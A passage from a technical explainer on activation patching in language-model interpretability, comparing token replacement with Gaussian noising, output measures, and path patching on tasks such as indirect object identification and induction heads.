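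This is an AND structure, as described in the previous section. The answer "Mary" requires both a signal about where to attend and the name Mary at that position, and denoising an S-inhibition head restores only the signal. Noising with the same pair of prompts would probably detect these heads, because their corrupted outputs would no longer make the name movers favor Mary. Wang and colleagues did find all four S-inhibition heads when they noised with ABC prompts, which also lack a repeated name. However, they restricted each change to chosen connections, so direction is not the only difference between their experiment and Zhang and Nanda's.

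Replacing S2 with IO avoids the problem because John and Mary are both still in the prompt, so restoring the S-inhibition signal is enough to redirect the name movers from one to the other. This experiment in effect finds heads that can switch the model's choice between two available names, while the other finds heads that can supply a name missing from the corrupted prompt. Each list of heads is correct for what its experiment tests, but neither is the list of heads that perform the task.

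The single-token edit that replaces only IO should behave much like the second experiment. The names in the edited prompt are John, Alice, John, which repeats the same name in the same positions as the clean prompt, so the S-inhibition heads should have nearly the same output and score close to zero. The name movers copy "Alice" instead of "Mary" and should stand out. If so, the difference between the two lists has little to do with the number of tokens edited, and one-token edits at different positions could produce both lists.

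The detection rule also affects the lists, because a head's effect has to be large relative to the other heads' effects, and the edit changes those too. Suppose that 140 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads have no effect and the other four each have an effect of 1. The mean is then about 0.03 and the standard deviation about 0.16, so the threshold is about 0.36. A head with an effect of 0.3 would go undetected, but it could pass if the four larger effects disappeared. When S2 becomes IO, each S-inhibition head can redirect several name movers at once, while a name mover contributes only its own output. Name movers 9.6 and 10.0 may therefore have had effects that were too small by comparison to be detected.

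Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens wherever a task allows it. Combining the two experiments does help, but together they detect only nine of the 26 heads in the published circuit. They still miss one S-inhibition head, both duplicate token heads, one of the two main induction heads, both previous token heads and all the backup name movers. Whether the different lists reflect different mechanisms or different views of the same one is a separate question, though Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found that circuits from one variant of this task often failed on another.

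### How the edit can hide heads from a probability measure

The choice of edit also determines how much the output measure can change. When S2 becomes IO, the original answer's average probability is about 0.03, which is already too low to reveal negative name mover 11.10. With ABC prompts, that probability falls to 0.0005 because "Mary" no longer appears in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda then detected neither negative name mover using probability, but detected both using logit difference.

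The conversion from logits to probabilities explains why. If a patch adds d to the logit of one token and leaves all other logits alone, that token's probability changes from p to

p' = p·e^d / (1 − p + p·e^d)

The following values show what happens when a head raises or lowers the logit by 1.

| Starting probability | After raising the logit by 1 | After lowering the logit by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 (average on clean prompts) | 0.72 | 0.26 |
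| 0.03 (S2 replaced with IO) | 0.078 | 0.011 |
| 0.0005 (ABC prompts) | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |

Raising or lowering the logit by 1 always moves the logit difference by 1, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability. Near 0.49, the probability rises or falls by equal amounts. At 0.03, raising the logit increases the probability by 0.048, but lowering it reduces the probability by only 0.019, so a harmful head looks less than half as important as an equally strong helpful one. At 0.0005, neither change reaches 0.001.

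Measuring probability can also miss helpful heads. A single name mover may raise the logit of "Mary" substantially and still leave its probability close to zero, because several heads normally raise that logit together. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S1 and IO with random names and measured probability, they detected name mover 9.9 but not 9.6, 10.0 or either negative name mover. With KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run, they detected all three name movers but neither negative one. They detected all five heads only with the logit difference.

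Comparing two corruptions by probability therefore changes both the information that the edit removes and the sensitivity of the measure. With denoising, a stronger corruption leaves less room for the probability to fall, so heads that oppose the answer are harder to detect. Adding random noise to S2, which the next section covers, leaves the original answer with a probability of about 0.13, and so more room than any of these replacements. Noising largely avoids this problem because the patched run starts from the clean prompt, where the right name has an average probability of 0.49, and removing a negative name mover's contribution can raise it.

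### Corruptions in papers from 2026

Recent papers have not settled on one corruption for this task. Senthil Kumar searched the unmodified GPT-2 small with the third-name edit and found 61 heads, including 25 of the 26 in the published circuit. This is far more complete than Zhang and Nanda's lists, but the edit does not fully explain the difference, because Senthil Kumar also scored connections instead of whole heads, used noising, and accepted 36 heads with no documented role.

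*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) changes the pair of names but keeps their order and the rest of the sentence fixed, so that any difference in activations reflects the names' identity and not their position. This is a good control for studying how the model represents names. But by Wang and colleagues' figures, position is the signal that matters most to the S-inhibition heads, and this design holds it constant. A low score for an induction head in such an experiment would therefore be weak evidence that the head is unimportant to the task.

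*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies how the behaviour develops in training, replaces the second mention of the repeated name and copies the resulting residual stream into the original run at S2 only. In the mature model, this patch has the opposite effect to the one it has in an earlier phase of training, when the model does worse than chance. The effect also reverses when a random vector of the same length replaces the activation, so the reversal doesn't depend on the substituted name. The effects of the interventions tested at S1, IO and the token after S1 don't change sign. As the title suggests, the second mention presumably first encourages the model to copy the subject and only later helps to suppress it. The same edit at the same token can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what that position contributes, depending on when in training the model is examined.

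*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to testing each property separately. It examines 137 prompts on which the model wrongly prefers the subject, using altered prompts that change the names, their positions or the object (the book, in the running example). Context affected the S-inhibition heads in a way that the tested circuit left out. When the circuit's name movers received the altered inhibition signal, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The circuit also left out an effect on how earlier parts of the model process the right name before the name movers retrieve it, and correcting only this omission reproduced 35 of the errors.

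The tests with different objects suggest that the object affects how strongly the model suppresses the subject, although the study could not identify which aspect of the object's meaning is responsible. Every edit in the table at the start of this section leaves the object unchanged, so even replacing all three names would not reveal a component that responds only to the word "book".

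## Replacing a token compared with adding noise to it

A patching experiment assumes that the model behaves in the corrupted and patched runs much as it does on ordinary text. Token replacement makes this plausible for the corrupted run, because the altered prompt is an ordinary sentence. The main alternative, Gaussian noising, keeps the prompt but adds random numbers to the embeddings of chosen tokens, which gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

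### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced Gaussian noising to find where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising in which the clean and corrupted runs use the same prompt. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower", which lowers the probability of "Paris". The researcher then restores the clean residual stream at one token and layer and measures how much that probability recovers.

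Each number in the embedding gets its own random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings over a sample of text. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues repeated each run with ten samples of it.

They used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. On the clean prompts, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27.0 per cent. Restoring a single value at the subject's last token raised the average probability to 19.5 per cent when they chose the best layer for each prompt, and to at most 15.0 per cent, at around layer 15, when they used the same layer for all prompts. To test MLP layers specifically, they restored several adjacent ones at once. They concluded that MLP layers in the early to middle part of the model recall the fact while processing the subject's last token.

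With weak noise, the model can still identify the subject, which leaves patching little to restore, while strong noise takes the model further from anything it encountered in training. Suppose the numbers in an embedding vary independently around zero with standard deviation σ. After noise with standard deviation kσ is added, the original embedding accounts for 1 / (1 + k²) of the result's squared length. That is a half for k = 1, a tenth for k = 3 and about a hundredth for k = 10. Replacing the token with a random one would change each number by only about 1.4σ, so noise of 3σ moves the embedding roughly twice as far. Real embeddings don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the trade-off is the same.

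Researchers still use the method, but with different amounts of noise. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) traces models that send each token through only a few of their many MLP blocks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traces models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Both set the noise level to 3 times a standard deviation, which the first computes over the whole embedding matrix and the second over subject tokens only. In all four models it examined, the second study found an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in MLP layers, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention layers. This suggests that the early site is not peculiar to GPT-2 XL, but it is not evidence that the site would appear without noise.

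### Five tasks compared

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replacement on five tasks, corrupting the same tokens with each method. In three of the tasks, they corrupted only one token.

| Task and model | Tokens corrupted | Replacement | Result with noise, compared with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | One: S2 | The other name | Nearly the same heads by logit difference |
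| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | One: the last two digits of the first year | 01 | Some shared heads, many different ones |
| Docstring, small attention-only model | One: the argument's name | A random word | Twice as many detections by logit difference |
| Factual recall, GPT-2 XL | The whole subject, usually several tokens | Another subject of equal length | A peak 2 to 5 times higher |
| Arithmetic, GPT-J | Two: both numbers in the final sum | Random numbers | A less sharp peak for addition and subtraction |

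For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". Each prompt served once as the clean prompt and once as the corrupted one. They then restored the outputs of five adjacent MLP layers at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, much as Meng and colleagues had found, but had no clear peak with replacement. The peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise than with replacement across the different numbers of adjacent layers they tried. When they restored one MLP layer at a time, the peak was weak or absent with either method.

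Part of the difference in height may come from the scoring. The clean prompts had an average logit difference of 6.85. Because each prompt was used as both clean and corrupted, the average under replacement must have been −6.85, a gap of 13.7 between the two runs. If noise only removed the preference for either answer, the gap would be about 6.85, and the same change in logits would receive twice the normalised score. Scoring by probability also favours noise, because the right answer's probability starts closer to zero under replacement. Neither effect readily explains why the curve changed shape.

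Another possible reason for the higher peak is that noise also disrupts what the two subjects share, such as both being landmarks, so patching has more to restore. The peak could then be an accurate measure of a broader effect, and Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory or inflated.

With replacement, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, and 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Replacement therefore gives stronger evidence than noise that the last token is important, but weaker evidence that particular layers are.

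On the greater-than task, where the model completes the end year of a war, Zhang and Nanda describe the heads found by the two methods as mostly disjoint. Their detailed results, from 300 prompts, show somewhat more agreement:

| Measure | Replacement | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, helpful heads | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Logit difference, harmful heads | None | 6.1, 8.6, 9.5 |
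| Probability, helpful heads | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| Probability, harmful heads | None | 5.9, 7.6 |

By logit difference, three of the five helpful heads are the same under both methods. Adding noise misses head 8.11 on both measures, but its main fault is that it identifies extra heads, and does so inconsistently. With noise, head 6.1 appears harmful by logit difference but helpful by probability.

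On the docstring task, where the model has to supply the name of a function's next argument, Zhang and Nanda patched each head at each token position in 200 examples. Measured by logit difference, replacing a token produced 7 detections and adding noise produced 14, including four heads that appeared harmful. Measured by probability, both methods detected only heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position. Earlier work had shown that these two heads move the argument's name to the output, so either method can detect a head whose effect is clear enough.

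Arithmetic reversed the pattern seen in factual recall. Zhang and Nanda gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, two solved problems and a third to complete, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token. For addition and subtraction, the effect was up to 4 times more concentrated with replacement than with noise. For multiplication, the concentration was nearly the same with both methods. Noise therefore doesn't always exaggerate localisation, so researchers can't correct for it by discounting every peak.

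A result with a sharp peak or a short list of heads is not necessarily more accurate. On the greater-than task, replacement agrees better with the circuit that earlier researchers published, and Zhang and Nanda count this in its favour. But they took the 01 edit from that work, so some agreement is expected. To show that noise gives wrong results and not just different ones, they needed evidence about what noise does inside the model.

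### Does noise disturb the mechanism itself?

They looked for this evidence in the indirect object task by either adding noise to S2 or replacing it with IO. Measured by logit difference, noise detected all seven heads that replacement detected, plus head 3.0, a duplicate token head in the published circuit. This makes sense because replacing S2 with IO still leaves one name repeated, while noise hides the repetition.

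With probability or KL divergence, however, noise missed two of those seven heads and marked another duplicate token head, 0.10, as harmful. This head normally helps, but Zhang and Nanda found that noise removed most of its usual attention from S2 to S1. They suspect that noise disrupts this head in particular because it is in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly.

Zhang and Nanda also measured where the name mover heads attend. On 500 clean prompts, these heads gave IO an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacing S2 with IO made S1 the correct answer, and the heads kept the same pattern with the names switched, giving most of their attention to S1. Under noise, IO received 0.26 and S1 received 0.21. They take this as a sign that noise disrupts the name movers' mechanism as well as removing the information it needs.

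The split in attention is weak evidence on its own. Without a readable S2, neither name occurs twice, so little in the prompt would favor either name even if the model were working normally. An ordinary prompt with a third name at S2, such as "When John and Mary went to the office, Alice gave a book to", might split the attention in much the same way.

They then restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers. The normalised logit difference recovered fully, to 1.04, when the token had been replaced, but reached only 0.49 when noise had been added. The name movers' attention also returned almost to its clean pattern with replacement but not with noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise sends additional corrupted information to the name movers, which the S-inhibition heads cannot counteract.

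Another possible explanation is that noise also removes any signal that depends only on some name being repeated. If such a signal reaches the name movers by another route, restoring the S-inhibition heads would be less effective even after a natural edit that removes the repetition. Comparing noise with a third name at S2 would distinguish the two explanations, because both corruptions remove the repetition but only noise creates an unnatural input. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

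Noise sometimes performed as well as replacement, or better. When S1 and IO were corrupted instead of S2, both methods identified the same five heads with logit difference as the metric. With probability as the metric, noise found all three name movers, while replacement found one.

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the token whenever possible, and adding noise only when no comparable token exists or the two prompts' tokens would not line up. This is sound advice for claims about a particular contrast, even if the evidence that noise breaks the model's mechanisms is incomplete. With noise, it is unclear whether a component matters because it carries the missing information or because it counteracts the disturbance. The one clear advantage of noise is that it removes information that two comparable tokens share, but a less similar replacement can do that too. For example, replacing a landmark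 with a person's name also removes the information that the subject is a landmark.

### Natural prompts and unnatural patched states

Replacing a token ensures natural text only for the corrupted run. The patched run combines activations from two prompts, and perhaps no real prompt would produce that combination. Suppose a researcher replaces S2 with IO and then restores one of the four S-inhibition heads. That head now steers attention away from John, while the other three steer it away from Mary. Each head's output is normal on its own, but the four would not normally occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, also warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted context.

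This mixing affects what a patching score measures. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, isolate the part of the effect that depends on the combination:

Interaction = clean − denoised − noised + corrupted

Each term is the output measure in one run, and "noised" here means copying in one corrupted activation, not adding random noise. The effect found by noising equals the effect found by denoising plus the interaction. In the earlier toy network, with both tokens corrupted, the interaction for component A is 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4 under the AND rule and 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 under the OR rule, so only one patching direction detects A in each case.

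Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the size of the interaction is limited by how much the edit changes the component, how much it changes the activations that bypass the component, and how nonlinear the later computation is. If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero. They then rank the attention heads in GPT-2 small by their effects under noising and under denoising, and measure the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical.

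| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one noun changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | 0.513 |
| Indirect object, ABC prompts | 0.509 |

These results favour corrupted prompts that stay close to the clean one, but changing only one token does not guarantee this. The usual greater-than edit also changes only one token, yet that task has one of the lowest correlations. Two tokens can look alike and still lead to quite different internal states. Strong Gaussian noise moves the embedding further than most replacements do, so it would probably increase the interactions, but this comparison did not include it.

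Combining parts of two natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r. Measured from the centre, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on the circle's edge. Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that exchanging coordinates can produce points outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found unnatural activations in real models, but with interventions other than copying a whole component's output.

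An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and the unnatural part v satisfies Wv = 0, v does not change the result. Other deviations activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on natural inputs. In their toy example, the network outputs "A" whenever any of three units is active. Natural members of class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural member of either class activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to one member of class B activates only the third unit. The network then outputs "A", as the researcher intended, but through a hidden pathway. This undermines a claim about how the network normally recognises class A, but not the claim that the intervention can change the output.

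In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They took four language models, ranging in size from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B, and added hidden pathways designed to stay inactive on every test prompt. They could then switch a pathway off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones was a poor way to detect patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, because the activations from these patches tended to lie closer to natural ones than those from genuine successes did. A third measure, Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how natural activations vary together, scored from 0.28 to 0.82 across tasks and models. *reward-lens* (2026),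 a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this distance to flag suspicious patches. A patch that passes such a check may still have worked through an unnatural route.

Liu and Chen therefore limited each MLP neuron after the patch to the range of values it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In the original models, without added pathways, they copied the full residual stream at one token between matched prompts, such as prompts that differed only in the gender or number of the subject noun. The answer did not depend substantially on neurons outside their natural range in any of the successful cases.

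This is reassuring for patching between controlled pairs, but the test misses some problems. It caught 80 to 94 per cent of the successes that came from the wrong mechanism when the added pathways pushed neurons outside their usual range, but at most 2.6 per cent when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Mixing activations from two ordinary prompts could easily produce such a combination. The test also leaves out attention heads and covers MLP neurons only at the last position.

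The clearest warning signs in an unmodified model came from interventions that Liu and Chen optimised to produce the desired answer while excluding the direction that normally carries the information. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent of the successful interventions on subject-verb agreement depended on neurons with activations outside their natural range. Ordinary patching copies an existing activation instead of searching for one that works, so it is probably less likely to succeed this way.

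### When a model recovers from replaced tokens

Even when the corrupted prompt is readable, a model may use the rest of the text to partly undo the corruption. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied this in two small attention-only models that continue number sequences, and in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They altered at least 10 per cent of the tokens in part of the prompt but kept the right answer the same. In the pretrained models, one alteration replaced words with function words such as "the" and "of". They counted the prompt as repaired if the model still gave the right answer.

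The small models had trained only on clean sequences, yet the larger one still got half of its answers right when about 40 per cent of the numbers were corrupted. Garg and Beck call this recovery spontaneous because training never required it. They don't make the same claim for the pretrained models, whose existing knowledge may also help them recover.

They then patched clean activations into the corrupted run. In the first layer of the larger small model, patching a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of patching an unaltered one. By the fourth or fifth layer, the unaltered positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect came from patching the last position. The pretrained models broadly followed this pattern. This shift alone doesn't demonstrate repair, because any information that affects the answer must eventually reach the last position.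 Causal tracing finds similar early and late sites when noise has largely removed the fact.

Comparing correct and incorrect answers gives better evidence of recovery. In the larger of the small models, when the answer was right, the residual stream at the last position stayed close in direction to its clean counterpart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). When the answer was wrong, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the final layer. Disabling half or all of the heads in any one layer changed accuracy little on average, so recovery did not depend on a single layer's heads.

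Garg and Beck also tested how well a linear approximation predicted the effect of moving the residual stream from its clean to its corrupted value. A quarter of the way there, the prediction was close for both successes and failures. At the full distance, its error was about 8 times larger for failures than for successes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' result implies that interactions are small where the model is nearly linear, so both studies suggest that patching scores are easier to interpret when the corruption moves the activations only a short way.

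Unlike these prompts, most patching pairs give the model nothing to repair. When the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, for example, "Rome" is the correct answer to the new prompt. Recovery is more likely when the edited token conflicts with the rest of the prompt, or when the remaining words let the model infer what is missing, which can also happen with Gaussian noise. The corrupted run then contains activity that helps the model recover, and patching may give a high score to a component that does little on the clean prompt.

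## Path patching

Ordinary patching shows that a component affects the output, but not which connections carry the effect. When a researcher changes one activation, every later component that depends on it changes too, and the output may respond through any of them. Path patching lets the changed activation reach the output only along chosen connections, so researchers can test a claim about which connections carry the effect.

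### Circuits that ordinary patching cannot tell apart

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two roles that a component B can play in component A's effect on an output C. In mediation, A acts on B, and B acts on C. In amplification or calibration, A acts on C directly, while B also reads A's output and strengthens or partly cancels A's effect. Ordinary patching cannot reliably separate the two. The table shows why, using toy circuits in which A is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

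| Circuit | Rules | Clean output | Noising A | Noising B | Noising only A → C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation by B | B = 4A, C = B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mediation by B and D | B = 2A, D = 2A, C = B + D | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Amplification by B | B = 2A, C = 2A + B | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Calibration by B | B = −2A, C = 6A + B | 4 | 0 | 6 | −2 |

Noising A lowers the output to 0 in every circuit, so it does not show the route. Noising B gives more information, but an output of 2 could mean either that A also acts on C directly or that the rest of A's effect passes through another component, D, which the researcher may not have thought to patch. Noising only the connection from A to C, while B and D keep their clean values, distinguishes the two cases because the output changes only if the direct connection exists.

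In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, ordinary patching similarly shows that the embedding of "Peace" matters, but not whether the early head or the later neuron uses it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that denoising just two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, would restore "Prize", so the head doesn't need "Peace". When noising everything else instead, the researcher has to keep both of these connections clean, as well as the one from the head to the neuron.

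### From a sender to a receiver

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for their study of the indirect object task. They chose one attention head as the sender and one or more later points in the model as receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, where the value input supplies the content that the head copies. It can also be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four runs:

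1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Start a third run on the clean prompt. Give the sender its corrupted output and hold every other attention head at its clean output.
3. Let the MLP layers and rescaling steps compute as usual, so that they respond to the change in the sender.
4. Record the value that each receiver would take in this run.
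5. Run the clean prompt once more, set only the receivers to their recorded values, and let everything after them compute as usual. The change in the logit difference measures the importance of the path.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another head. Routes through MLP layers stay open, so a "direct" path here is one with no other attention head in between. The self-repair studies define a direct effect more strictly, excluding all later components.

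This procedure also keeps backup heads from reacting. If the receiver is the final residual stream, later heads cannot compensate for a corrupted name mover, so the score measures the name mover's own contribution. To find the backup heads, Wang and colleagues had to repeat the search with the name movers disabled.

They worked backwards from the output, using the heads they found at each stage to choose the receivers for the next. They took the corrupted activations from ABC prompts and averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs.

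| Receivers | Senders found | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Final residual stream | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers |
| Final residual stream | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers |
| Queries of the name movers | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 0.1, 3.0 | Duplicate token heads |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction heads |
| Keys of the induction heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token heads |

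Path patching shows how heads connect, which a list of important heads would not. For instance, the four S-inhibition heads act on the queries of the name movers. When Wang and colleagues corrupted all four connections at once, the name movers paid more attention to S1 and less to IO.

Separating the routes also showed that one head can have opposite effects on the same receiver. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the values of the S-inhibition heads but work against it through the keys. Ordinary patching measures only the net effect. This may be one reason Zhang and Nanda detected no duplicate token heads when they replaced names, although their patching direction and detection threshold also differed.

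The search still depended on the researchers' judgement about where to look. Wang and colleagues didn't trace the name movers' values, because these heads appeared simply to copy names. They also left out the keys, reasoning that IO comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain much task-specific information. They would have missed an important connection through either input.

### Giving every path its own input

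Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of complete paths from input to output. A hypothesis in their sense states which paths matter for a behaviour on a given distribution of prompts, and it implies that corrupting all the others will leave the output unchanged. They call the clean input the reference input, x_r, and the corrupted one the counterfactual input, x_c. The test has four steps:

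1. Write the model as a graph of functions, in which each function passes its result to later ones.
2. Wherever several functions use the same result, copy the computation that produces it, so that each function has a separate copy. Continue until every path starts from its own copy of the input.
3. Feed x_r to the important paths and x_c to the rest.
4. Compare the output with the model's normal output on x_r.

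Copying the shared parts doesn't change the model's output when every copy of the input has the same value. The copies only make it possible to corrupt one path without disturbing another that shares some of its components.

If G(x) is the model's normal output and G_H(x_r, x_c) is the output under hypothesis H, the average unexplained effect is

AUE(H) = E[δ(G(x_r), G_H(x_r, x_c))]

Here δ measures how much two outputs differ, for example by their absolute difference, and E is the average over pairs of inputs. To put this on a common scale, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues divide it by the average total effect, which is the effect of corrupting every path:

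ATE = E[δ(G(x_r), G(x_c))]

Proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

A hypothesis that counts every path as important scores 100 per cent, and one that counts none scores 0. The score can fall below 0 if corrupting some of the paths changes the output more than corrupting all of them.

All the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input, x_c. Suppose three components compute the same function f and a later component averages their results. With one shared x_c, the average is f(x_c), a value the model could produce on a real input. If each component had a different counterfactual input, the later component would average three values that, together, might be unlike anything it normally receives.

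### A worked example

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate the copying step with a two-layer network:

G(x) = f1(A) + A, where A = f0(x) + x

The first layer, f0, affects the output both through f1 and directly. Giving each path its own input produces

G_T = f1(f0(x3) + x2) + f0(x1) + x0

There are four paths. The input x3 goes through f0 and then f1, x2 goes through f1 only, x1 goes through f0 only, and x0 goes straight to the output.

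To see the effect of patching, let f0(x) = 2x, f1(z) = z² and x_r = 1. Then A = 2 + 1 = 3, and the normal output is 9 + 3 = 12. The table shows the output for two counterfactual inputs.

| Paths that receive x_c | Output if x_c = 0 | Output if x_c = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| Both paths through f0 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the path through f0 and f1 | 4 | 12 |
| Only the direct path from f0 to the output | 10 | 6 |
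| All four | 0 | 30 |

With x_c = 0, patching f0 everywhere lowers the output by 10. Path patching splits this drop into 8 through f1 and 2 through the direct path, so most of f0's effect passes through f1.

With x_c = −2, the path through f1 shows no effect. The corrupted value of f0 is −4, so f1 receives −4 + 1 = −3 instead of 3, and both numbers square to 9. The network still uses this path, but patching with this corrupted input doesn't detect it.

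The proportion explained has the same weakness. Under the false hypothesis that every path matters except the one through f0 and f1, the unexplained effect with x_c = 0 is 12 − 4 = 8 and the total effect is 12, so the hypothesis explains 1 − 8/12, or 33 per cent. With x_c = −2, it explains 100 per cent, so a single contrast can give a false hypothesis about paths a perfect score. If the two counterfactuals are equally common, the average unexplained effect is 4 and the average total effect is 15, so the hypothesis explains 73 per cent.

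### Testing an account of induction heads

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known account of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Given "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan", because that token followed "N" earlier. According to the account, a previous token head records at the position of "athan" that the preceding token was "N". At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to "athan" and copies it.

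The study used a model with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLP layers. Head 0.0 was the previous token head, and 1.5 and 1.6 were induction heads. The reference inputs were the first 300 tokens of 100,000 texts. Each counterfactual input was a text drawn at random from the same collection, so most of its tokens differed from those of the reference input. The output measure was the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

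Corrupting every path through the two induction heads changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. This change is the zero point of the scoring scale, so a score measures how much of the induction heads' contribution a hypothesis captures. The rest of the model stays intact throughout.

They split the standard account into separate claims about the three inputs of the induction heads:

- The value input depends only on the token to copy, which it reads directly from the embedding.
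- The query input depends only on the current token, again directly.
- The key input depends only on the previous token head.

| Claim about | Initial version | First refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

Each separate test corrupts paths into only one of the three inputs, while the joint test imposes all the restrictions at once. This is why the three claims each explain about half or more of the effect when tested separately, but only 28.2 per cent when tested together. A researcher who had run only the separate tests would have been far too confident in the account.

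The first refinement came from the attention patterns, which showed that several heads in the first layer attend partly from a token to itself. These heads pass on a transformed copy of the token, which the induction heads could have learned to use. Allowing these paths helped a great deal for values and queries but little for keys, where the researchers had also removed the influence of tokens before the immediately preceding one. They took the small improvement for keys as a sign that those earlier tokens were useful after all.

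Allowing the keys and queries to depend on a window of three recent tokens, the shortest that performed well, then raised the joint score to 55.2 per cent. The model apparently matches both single tokens and longer patterns, so a repeated pair of tokens can be better evidence for what comes next than one repeated token.

For the last refinement, the researchers looked at the tokens on which corrupting the supposedly unimportant paths into head 1.5 raised the loss. Many were repeated names, such as the first part of "Batiste". They proposed that this head also performs "parroting", attending to earlier tokens that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Results on selected tokens fit this idea. Where induction was helpful, the unexplained effect was 0.219 against a baseline of 0.907, so the hypothesis explained 76 per cent. On repeated uncommon tokens, the figures were 0.777 and 1.444, or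 46 per cent.

Adding the paths needed for parroting brought the final score to 73.5 per cent. The unexplained effect on loss fell from about 0.50 to 0.19 per token. The standard account was therefore correct in what it described, but it left out most of what these two heads do on ordinary text.

With a single-token corruption, where the counterfactual text differed from the reference text only in the first "N", corrupting the paths from earlier tokens would have changed nothing. The initial claim about the keys would have scored no worse for ignoring those tokens, and the researchers would have had no reason to look for longer patterns.

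A high score shows only that the chosen paths are sufficient, so path patching can still miss parts of an OR structure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where a hypothesis that includes just enough of them for a majority has no unexplained effect.

### What a contrast between numbers leaves out

Another experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows the effect of a narrow edit on real heads. They gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The organization estimates that N-", where N was a number from 0 to 100. The model usually continues with another number, often a somewhat larger one. For each head, they corrupted all paths through it by either substituting a different number or adding Gaussian noise to the original.

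| Head | Normal probability of a number | After noise | After another number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 88.1% | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 88.1% | 83.9% | 88.3% |

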